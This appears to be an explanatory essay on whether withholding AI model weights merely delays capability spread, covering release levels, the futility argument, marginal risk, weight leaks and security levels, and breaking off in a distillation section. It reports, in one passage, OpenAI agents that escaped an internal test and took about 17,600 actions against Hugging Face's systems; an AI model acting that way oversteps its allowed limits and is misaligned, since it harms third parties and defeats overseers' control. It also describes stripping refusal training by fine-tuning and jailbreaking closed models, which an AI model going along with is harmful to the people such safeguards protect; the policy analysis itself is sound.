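# Does withholding AI model weights only delay the spread of capabilities?

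## Model weights and the ways of releasing them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest large language models on private servers and sell access, while Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, post theirs on the internet. A common objection to withholding weights is that capabilities spread anyway, so a developer that does so only delays the day when everyone has something as good. Testing this objection requires specifying what a developer withholds, from whom, and what changes once it releases them.

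### What weights are

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights (or parameters, which means the same thing here). During training, an algorithm works through vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to dials, until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. To write an answer, a program converts the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a score for every word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp can do this for many different models, and most of what the developer paid for is in the weights.

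Developers create those weights in two rounds of training. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent by training it on example conversations, tasks with a score for success, and requests it should refuse.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, gives an idea of how much post-training can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power put into post-training, particularly reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) across hundreds of fields of work. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can attempt the same kind of post-training, within the limits of their hardware.

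### What a holder of the weights can do

A customer of a hosted service sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. Someone with the weights can run the model without the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: users can host the model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to particular tasks, pay only for computing, and keep a version that the developer cannot change or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights, because it studies what happens inside the model.

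Adaptation usually means fine-tuning, a much shorter extra round of training on the holder's own examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, mentions minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes among the uses. It also puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts with the finished product and pays none of that cost. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they do it on their own machines and never give the customer the altered weights.

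Running a model from its weights requires a machine with enough memory. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is enough to hold the model's 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Kimi K3 would not fit on the same pair even at half a byte per weight, because it would still take up 1.4 terabytes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, as ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025) notes. People without a large enough machine can rent access to a model that another company runs. Together AI, Fireworks AI and several other companies offered Muse Spark Open over the internet on the day of its release, so many people also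 use open-weight models as a service, but from companies other than the developer.

### The range of release

*Open* and *closed* are the ends of a scale. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) divided it into six levels, from models that no outsider can use to full publication. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Five positions on the scale matter for how capabilities spread.

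A developer can keep a model internal, for its own staff only. Outsiders then learn what it can do late or not at all. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the release dates of public models and added that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Published figures for the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, therefore cover only public models.

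The next position is restricted release, which gives only selected users the model or access to it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual form, in which trusted partners use the model through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers) while the developer looks for dangerous features. If the developer finds a problem, it can update the model or shut it down with little disruption, because few people depend on it yet.

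The next position is a public service that anyone can sign up to use, through an app or an API. Most Claude and GPT users get access this way. A model at any of these three positions is closed, since the developer keeps the weights.

Beyond this point anyone can download the weights, and the model is open-weight whatever its licence says. In the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, describes the differing licence conditions that companies attach to their models. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require firms that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of $20 million. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requires a security review above $10 billion. Others require a label such as "Built with Llama" or forbid certain uses. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma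 models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, though it is hard to see how that would work on a computer with no internet connection. Courts have tested few of these clauses.

A free licence lets people use, change, sell and pass on a model with almost no conditions. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen models use Apache 2.0, both standard in software. The Linux Foundation has written a similar licence specifically for models, and in OpenMDW (2026) it counts 12 groups of publishers that had adopted it by August. The choice of licence also affects which companies can sell access to a model. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's API on its cloud platform. GeekWire explained that those rights did not cover the new models because they were released under Apache 2.0, so any cloud company could offer them, and Amazon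 did so immediately.

A model released under a free licence is not fully open source unless its developer also provides enough information about the training data and code for others to study and rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition requires. Some models are fully open, though, such as the OLMo series from the research institute Ai2.

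A model can move along the scale, but it cannot become closed again once its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so the model was closed for twelve days.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

With a hosted service, every request passes through machines that the developer controls, and most safeguards (the measures that stop a model helping with harm) depend on this. The developer can log each account's requests, ban users, restrict new users, and run classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. When somebody finds a way round the rules, the developer can fix the fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the name for this arrangement, "structured access", to the researcher Toby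 Shevlane.

Once the weights are public, people can run the model on computers the developer has no access to, so the developer can't ban those users or screen their requests. A company that hosts the model for others can add its own monitoring, but a user who dislikes it can switch hosts or run the model at home. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes this as a loss of control over users and of visibility into what they do.

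The developer also cannot recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes this as having "no undo button". Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does little against a determined person, who needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

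Trained refusals, by contrast, are included in the download, because post-training writes them into the weights. Anyone who has the weights can overwrite these refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" in this situation. Its testers hardly needed such retraining when they measured the hacking skills of recent open-weight models, because the safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers repeated the request a few times.

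Users also get around the refusals of closed models with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and NTIA points out that customers can weaken safeguards through fine-tuning services. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model still has its other safeguards and can respond.

Some defences might also keep working after the weights are published. The most promising one leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the skill and fine-tuning has less to uncover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot reduced the hacking data before it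 released the weights. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harm before publishing them, to see what an attacker could achieve, and found that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It is uncertain how much reassurance such results can offer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists estimating the worst that a model might do after realistic tampering as an open problem.

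### Weights, methods and capability

People who say that AI "spreads" may mean that weights, methods or capability spread, and these do not always move together.

Weights spread like any other file, through exact copies that do everything the original does. Methods are the knowledge of how to make such a model, including its design, the selection of data, and the techniques that keep a long training run stable. They spread through papers and through employees who change jobs. Capability is what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a second developer can reach the same capability by training its own weights.

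In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. The capability had spread even though OpenAI had not published o1's weights. A developer can also publish weights while revealing few of its methods. For example, a person can run Kimi K3 for years without learning what data it was trained on.

The recipient matters just as much. Another large developer has the data centres, engineers and money to turn methods into a model of its own. Somebody with an ordinary computer cannot do this, however good the instructions, and depends on a finished model that is small enough to run at home or cheap enough to rent. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and then to anyone who wants it, therefore has two stages, which can run at different speeds. With R1, the capability went first from one large developer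 to another, and then, because DeepSeek published the weights, to everybody else. In August 2025, *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave an estimate covering both stages, reporting that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

### Who publishes leading weights in late 2026

The best public models are closed. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, on the index Raschka uses, which combines many tests. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached about three months earlier. Mozilla found the same order on a related index in September, with closed models in the first four places and open ones in the next four.

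Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open weights: Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen). Among American companies, Anthropic offers Claude only as a service. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models, gpt-oss and Gemma respectively, but not those of their best models. Meta likewise released Muse Spark Open in October but is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

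Amazon joined the publishers of open-weight models on 1 December with Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for programming and agents. It scores 323 on Raschka's index, the highest of any American open-weight model. Amazon released it under its own licence, which Cornelißen (2026) judges generous but not open source in *Amazon Ergo*. Amazon's Peter DeSantis concedes that Ergo does not match the best closed models.

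## The futility argument, premise by premise

With open-weight models only about three months behind the best closed ones, a developer that withholds its weights seems to gain very little. Defenders of open release often argue this way, and the full argument has five premises:

1. A capability that one developer reaches will eventually reach everyone.
2. It will do so soon.
3. Withholding weights changes the date only a little.
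4. So short a delay does little for safety.
5. The costs of withholding fall mainly on legitimate users.

Therefore developers should not withhold weights.

### Facts and values in the premises

Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts, and past releases are evidence for or against them. Whether they are true depends heavily on who counts as "everyone", because a capability usually reaches other large developers before the public. Evidence that states catch up within months therefore does not show that criminal gangs will.

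Premise 3 is also empirical, but it compares what happens if a developer withholds its weights with what happens if it publishes them, and only one of these will occur. If a developer withholds its weights and a competitor publishes an equal model 90 days later, withholding has delayed the spread of that capability by 90 days. The gap is that short partly because several companies with strong models choose to publish them. A single company has to take their behaviour as given, but a government, or the companies acting together, could change it. Premise 3 may therefore be true of one developer's decision but false of a policy that covers them all.

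Premises 4 and 5 both mix fact and value. Premise 4 depends on how quickly hospitals can repair their software, which is a factual question, and on how many prevented attacks would justify three months without the weights, which is a value judgment. For premise 5, research can show who bears the burden of the delay, but not how much it matters that those people have done nothing wrong. Since premise 5 covers only who bears the burden, the argument also needs a premise that its defenders often leave out, that this burden outweighs whatever safety the delay provides.

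### How a short delay can still matter

The first three premises can all be true while the fourth is false. For example, a developer might build a model that finds security holes in common software far better than any existing tool. For 90 days it gives access only to the people who maintain that software, and they repair four fifths of the holes the model can find. On day 91 a competitor publishes the weights of an equally good model. The capability has reached everyone, it did so soon, and the restriction delayed it by only three months. Yet attackers who download the new model find only a fifth of the holes they would have found on day one. Researchers call such an interval an adaptation buffer.

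Some simple algebra separates two benefits of delay. Suppose that publishing a model now would lead to an average harm of *h* per month over the next *T* months. Withholding it prevents that harm for *L* months, after which the capability arrives anyway and causes harm at a rate of *h′*. The total saving is

*hL* + (*h* − *h′*)(*T* − *L*).

The first term, the harm avoided during the delay, shrinks as the delay gets shorter. The second depends on what defenders do with the time. In the software example it is large, even though *L* is only three months. It could also be zero or negative, because defenders can use published weights too and might prepare faster with them. Much of the disagreement over premise 4 is about the sign of this term.

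In biology, the first term might be enormous and the second small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. A three-month delay would be too short to build that defence, but it would still postpone the danger by three months.

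A short delay also limits the losses in premise 5. If legitimate users lose a benefit of *b* per month, a delay of *L* months loses them *bL*, so anyone who calls three months trivial for safety needs to explain why it is a serious loss for a start-up. They could answer that the delay recurs with each new generation of models and keeps the start-up permanently three months behind, but it does the same to attackers who rely on open weights.

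### Who has made the argument

Mark Zuckerberg gave one of the best-known versions of this argument in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a letter released with Meta's Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He wrote that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He argued that hostile states are good at espionage and that a model fits on a thumb drive. In a world of closed models, he said, those states and a few big companies would have the best AI while universities and small businesses went without. These claims are versions of premises 1, 3 and 5. On safety, he argued that wide access would let large institutions check the power of smaller bad actors.

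A year later, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that his new manifesto on "personal superintelligence" acknowledged that Meta needed to be careful about what it released because of the risks of advanced AI. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open and kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. It may have commercial reasons for that, and Zuckerberg's change of mind does not refute his earlier letter. But being careful about releases for safety reasons only makes sense if withholding can achieve something.

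Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's most prominent recent defence of open weights, relies much less on inevitability. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and many other companies signed the letter, which is dated 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the release of Kimi K3, which alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to American models. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue mainly that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. They come closest to the futility argument when they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

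Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also focuses on defence. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI", citing his company's own experience. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that had escaped an internal test carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems in July. Its staff turned to closed models for help but were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they used a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

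This is good evidence that safeguards can burden legitimate users, at least in one emergency, but it does not show that defenders generally gain more than attackers from open weights. Delangue also has a commercial interest, since Hugging Face distributes open models. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's view overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

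Other writers use the argument against a different kind of restriction. In July 2026 the US government was considering limits on Americans' access to Chinese open-weight models. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* objected that "restrictions do not make those models disappear" and would hurt American start-ups. Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter but disputes its claims about safeguards and defence. He also thinks that such a ban would not affect the people it is meant to stop, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The futility argument is strongest here because the weights are already public, whereas a developer that has not yet published its weights can still withhold them.

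Elizabeth Seger and co-authors considered that developer's decision in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some upcoming models might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open-sourcing, and that developers should not open-source those models, at least at first. They accepted that open-sourcing had done a great deal of good in software and in most of AI. Their argument does not require keeping the weights secret forever, so premises 1 and 2 barely weaken it. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, which would reduce the downsides in premise 5.

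### A strong version and a weak one

In its strong version, the futility argument holds that restriction achieves nothing. The weak version holds that it achieves less than it costs.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* comes close to the strong version. It argues that restricting a model fails to contain the capability, and cites security firms that used older open-weight models to get results comparable to those of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos. Yet it also suggests that restriction may control "who can use it easily". If so, restriction still achieves something, because many criminals are not especially skilled or patient, and some will give up on an attack that requires them to coordinate several weaker models.

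Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend the weak version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They grant that limiting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they estimate that the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. They argue that to hold capabilities back for longer, governments would have to license models and restrict both open weights and paid access, with stricter rules as AI improved. They would rather focus on resilience, for example by paying people to find flaws in software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

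Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), adds that a society relying on restriction is badly exposed if the weights leak. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reaches a similar conclusion about controls on chips and models. It compares AI to malware rather than uranium and recommends protecting the systems in which people use AI.

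One well-documented case in which a delay let defenders prepare would refute the strong version. It would not refute the weak version, which depends on how the benefits of delay compare with its drawbacks. But the weak version also supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw, because Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object to government compulsion. A company does not need a licensing regime to wait three months before publishing, and hospitals can improve their defences in the meantime.

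### Hirschman's futility thesis

People made arguments of this form long before AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of objections to social reform and found three recurring types. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, and the jeopardy thesis holds that it will endanger something valuable society already has. The futility thesis holds that the reform will change nothing that matters, because some deeper law determines the outcome. Hirschman's examples include Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, who thought a small elite would keep ruling even if everyone could vote. People who make the futility argument about model weights treat the spread of capabilities as the deeper law.

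Hirschman thought that people who make futility arguments tend to declare failure too early, before anyone has had time to see a reform work or to improve it. They can also mistake the survival of a broad pattern for proof that nothing has changed. For example, elites may still govern after everyone gets the vote, but they can lose elections. Similarly, a capability may reach everyone whatever its developer does, but still cause less harm if it arrives after people have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit.

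Hirschman also noticed that the futility and perversity arguments are hard to combine, since a measure that changes nothing can hardly do great damage. R Street comes close to combining them when it argues that American restrictions fail to contain capabilities and also drive users to Chinese models. The two claims are compatible, because one is about what people can do and the other is about whose products they use. But restrictions that can redirect a world market have some effect, and the claim that they have none on misuse needs evidence.

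None of this makes the futility argument false. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, and that protesters printed the code on T-shirts. The government eventually relented. Some restrictions are futile, and we can find out which by looking at how the restricted technology spreads and what people do in the meantime.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

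A related argument concerns what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is close to zero, even when the subject is alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was the 2023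 paper by Seger and co-authors, which gave no evidence of marginal risk in its treatment of cyberattacks. That left the danger unproven but did not show that it was small.

They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because such tools had existed for years and defenders had better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models let people with no special skill make pictures of a particular person. The first judgement dates from February 2024 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

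The result depends on what the analyst compares the new model with. On the index Raschka uses, Amazon's Ergo scored 323 when Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was already available to download. By that measure, Amazon added almost nothing to what the public could do, though a single score may not reflect differences in particular skills. If Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, it would raise the best open score by 31 points.

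Ten companies could make almost the same gain in small steps if each published a model three points better than the last. Each could truthfully say that its release added little. Every release raises the baseline and so lowers the marginal risk of the next, and nobody can withdraw the earlier models. A rule that counts only the latest step could therefore allow all ten, even if it would have blocked a single 30-point improvement. Better defences, however, may make a model that was dangerous two years ago fairly harmless today.

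The baseline can also be a closed model, and publishing weights adds less risk when people can already get around the safeguards of an equally capable one. In SaferAI's tests, The Next Web reported, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark. But the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

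The futility argument goes further by setting the baseline at what everyone will have in a few months anyway, so even a large jump in capability seems to add little. This comparison leaves out the value of those months, which is the subject of premise 4. The argument also depends on other developers publishing, and they may be using the same argument to justify their own releases.

A fixed standard would avoid this problem. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous assessment of its risks, and Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But a fixed standard could block a model when an equally dangerous one is already available to download. Legitimate users would then lose access to the blocked model for almost no gain in safety, as the futility argument implies. Marginal risk is the better guide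 in that case, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that it cannot settle a release decision by itself, because their framework has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

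## Leaks and theft of weights

A withheld capability reaches the public most directly when the weights themselves are leaked or stolen. The standard example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta meant to share only with approved researchers in 2023. A week after the announcement, anyone could download it. Because Meta had been sending LLaMA's files to people outside the company, the leak is weak evidence about models whose weights never leave the developer's servers.

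### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presents the model as a help to researchers without much computing infrastructure. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and on benchmarks it matched or beat much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Meta decided each application individually.

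On Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy to take down. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that the download contained the entire package. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher who could compare the download with the official version, told The Verge that they matched.

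Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from, but the files were easy to trace. The developer shawwn (2023) recalled in a published interview that he had downloaded them from Facebook itself. Whoever made the package had apparently left in a personal download link from Meta, which still worked.

Meta's spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company said it would continue its open research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". The model was still fairly closed to the general public, but any malicious person who went looking could find it.

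On 6 June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. Hawley's office published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). The senators granted that open models help research and competition, but they called the protections around LLaMA "seemingly minimal" and the leak predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API instead of sending the files.

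By then, Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. Other people were using the model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. The senators expected fraud, malware and harassment to follow, but the misuse they could cite was minor. This is weak evidence about what a leak of a much more capable model would do.

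The leak also mattered less once Meta changed its policy and, in July 2023, released Llama 2, a stronger successor that almost anyone could download. The leak therefore gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early.

### Why sending out files is risky

Every researcher whom Meta approved received a complete copy, and only one of them had to pass it on. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does so is

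1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Sending weights to a large group in practice only delays their publication. If each recipient has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the overall risk is about 2% with 20 recipients but 63% with 1,000. Meta could have vetted applicants more carefully, but as their number grew, even good vetting would probably have failed to prevent a leak.

The French company Mistral had a similar but smaller leak in January 2024, when an unknown user posted a strong model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an early Mistral model and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, whose weights were already public.

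*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only these two cases. It classes one as a definite leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and says the other arguably qualifies. In both cases, the developer had given copies of the model to outsiders.

At least one company's private weights have leaked publicly. NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images, suffered a breach in October 2022, and its image model was soon circulating on BitTorrent. NovelAI had built that model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the leak gave people only the company's improvements to a model they could already download. A start-up's security in 2022 is a poor guide to security at Google or Anthropic in 2026, and there is no public record of a comparable leak of a leading language model that its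 developer offered only as a service.

### RAND's five security levels

How hard weights are to steal depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
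| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND also lists the minimum measures for each level. At level 2, a developer keeps weights only on servers, not on employees' own machines. At level 3, the few employees who work with the weights do so through software that makes copying difficult, and the developer has a programme to detect insider threats. At level 5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND judged in mid-2024 that no company could yet achieve level 5 and that it would probably take help from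 national security agencies to do so.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, because wider access makes a leak more likely, as it did with Meta's long list of recipients. Others considered such a small number unnecessary or unworkable.

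RAND regards the large size of a model's weights as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice and block. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter made theft sound easy because a model fits on a thumb drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold even the 1.4 terabytes of a compressed Kimi K3, but a thief first has to get the file out of the data centre. Level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying 1.4 terabytes would take 16 days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would get in the way of legitimate use.

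AI companies do not say which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the Far.ai website, says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though less often than before. Any company that allows this falls short of RAND's level 2. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft first published in 2026, begins to specify what level 5, the highest, would require of a working AI data centre.

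### The incidents of October 2026

Two incidents in October 2026 showed that people can get past some of the defences of leading AI companies, but neither company reported any loss of weights.

An OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found the device on 30 September, called in the FBI and dismissed the engineer. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data, but this was provisional because the FBI was still investigating at the time.

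A recorder in a meeting room is better suited to stealing methods than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can reveal a valuable technique, whereas a model's weights can be a trillion numbers, too many to read aloud. Only a rival with its own data centres could make much use of such a technique.

Cathedral, a security start-up taking part in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, used AI agents to get into the company's systems. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents entered through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but said they never reached its source code or weights. It accused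 Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. If so, Anthropic protects its own systems better than its salary records. But this is Anthropic's account, and Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, so the test does not show how far a hostile intruder could have gone. An unnamed US official said that if a new start-up could do this, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind".

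People can also gain access to a closed model without taking its weights, as outsiders did with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The developer can cut off this access, which it can't do once weights have leaked.

### Stolen copies and public copies

Public reports reveal open leaks much more reliably than they reveal espionage. When someone posts a model's weights for anyone to download, people notice within days, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, because announcing it would lead the developer to fix the security flaw it exploited, and publishing the weights would give them to the state's rivals. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. One or more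 governments may already have copies of leading closed models, and the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they do not.

This partly supports Zuckerberg's claim that closing American models will not keep them from hostile states. If RAND is right about level 5, a developer cannot count on keeping its weights from a very capable state that makes stealing them a top priority. But such a theft gives the model to one government, while premise 1 of the futility argument is about everyone. A ransomware gang gains nothing from an intelligence agency's copy unless the agency passes it on.

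A stolen copy also goes out of date. The thief can improve it but has to steal again to get the developer's next model, and each theft gives the defenders another chance to notice. A state could keep up this way for years, though probably at greater risk and expense than if the developer published each model.

So theft is a serious objection to withholding weights when the aim is to stay ahead of a major power, but a much weaker one when the aim is to keep a capability away from criminals and terrorists. Level 3 security would probably stop most of them from stealing the weights. It would also guard against a disgruntled employee posting the weights online.

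### How much leaks shorten a delay

Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, so a leak makes little difference unless it happens quickly. If a closed model had a 10% chance per year of leaking to the public, the chance of a leak within 90 days would be about 2.6%. The 10% is only an illustration, since there are too few cases to estimate the real figure. On average, such a leak would come about halfway through the 90 days and shorten the delay by about 45 days, so the expected delay would fall from 90 days to just under 89. Even if the annual risk were 50%, the expected delay would fall by only about a week. Public leaks therefore matter little to a single developer deciding whether to publish, and premise 3 has to depend on competitors that build and release equally good models.

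The longer a policy tries to keep a capability closed, the more leaks matter. If a developer has a 10% risk of a leak each year, it has a 41% chance of a leak within five years. If five developers have models with the capability, and each runs that risk independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks within five years is 93%. A government that wants to withhold a dangerous capability for that long would need to forbid every developer that has it to publish the weights and set security standards for them all.

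## Distillation from closed models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets customers of a closed model use its answers to build a competitor, even if the developer keeps the weights secure. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. How far distillation undermines the case for withholding weights depends on how much a model can learn from another model's answers.

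### The original method

Distillation began as a way to make a company's own models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. A network that classifies images gives each possible label *i* a score *z*<sub>i</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities:

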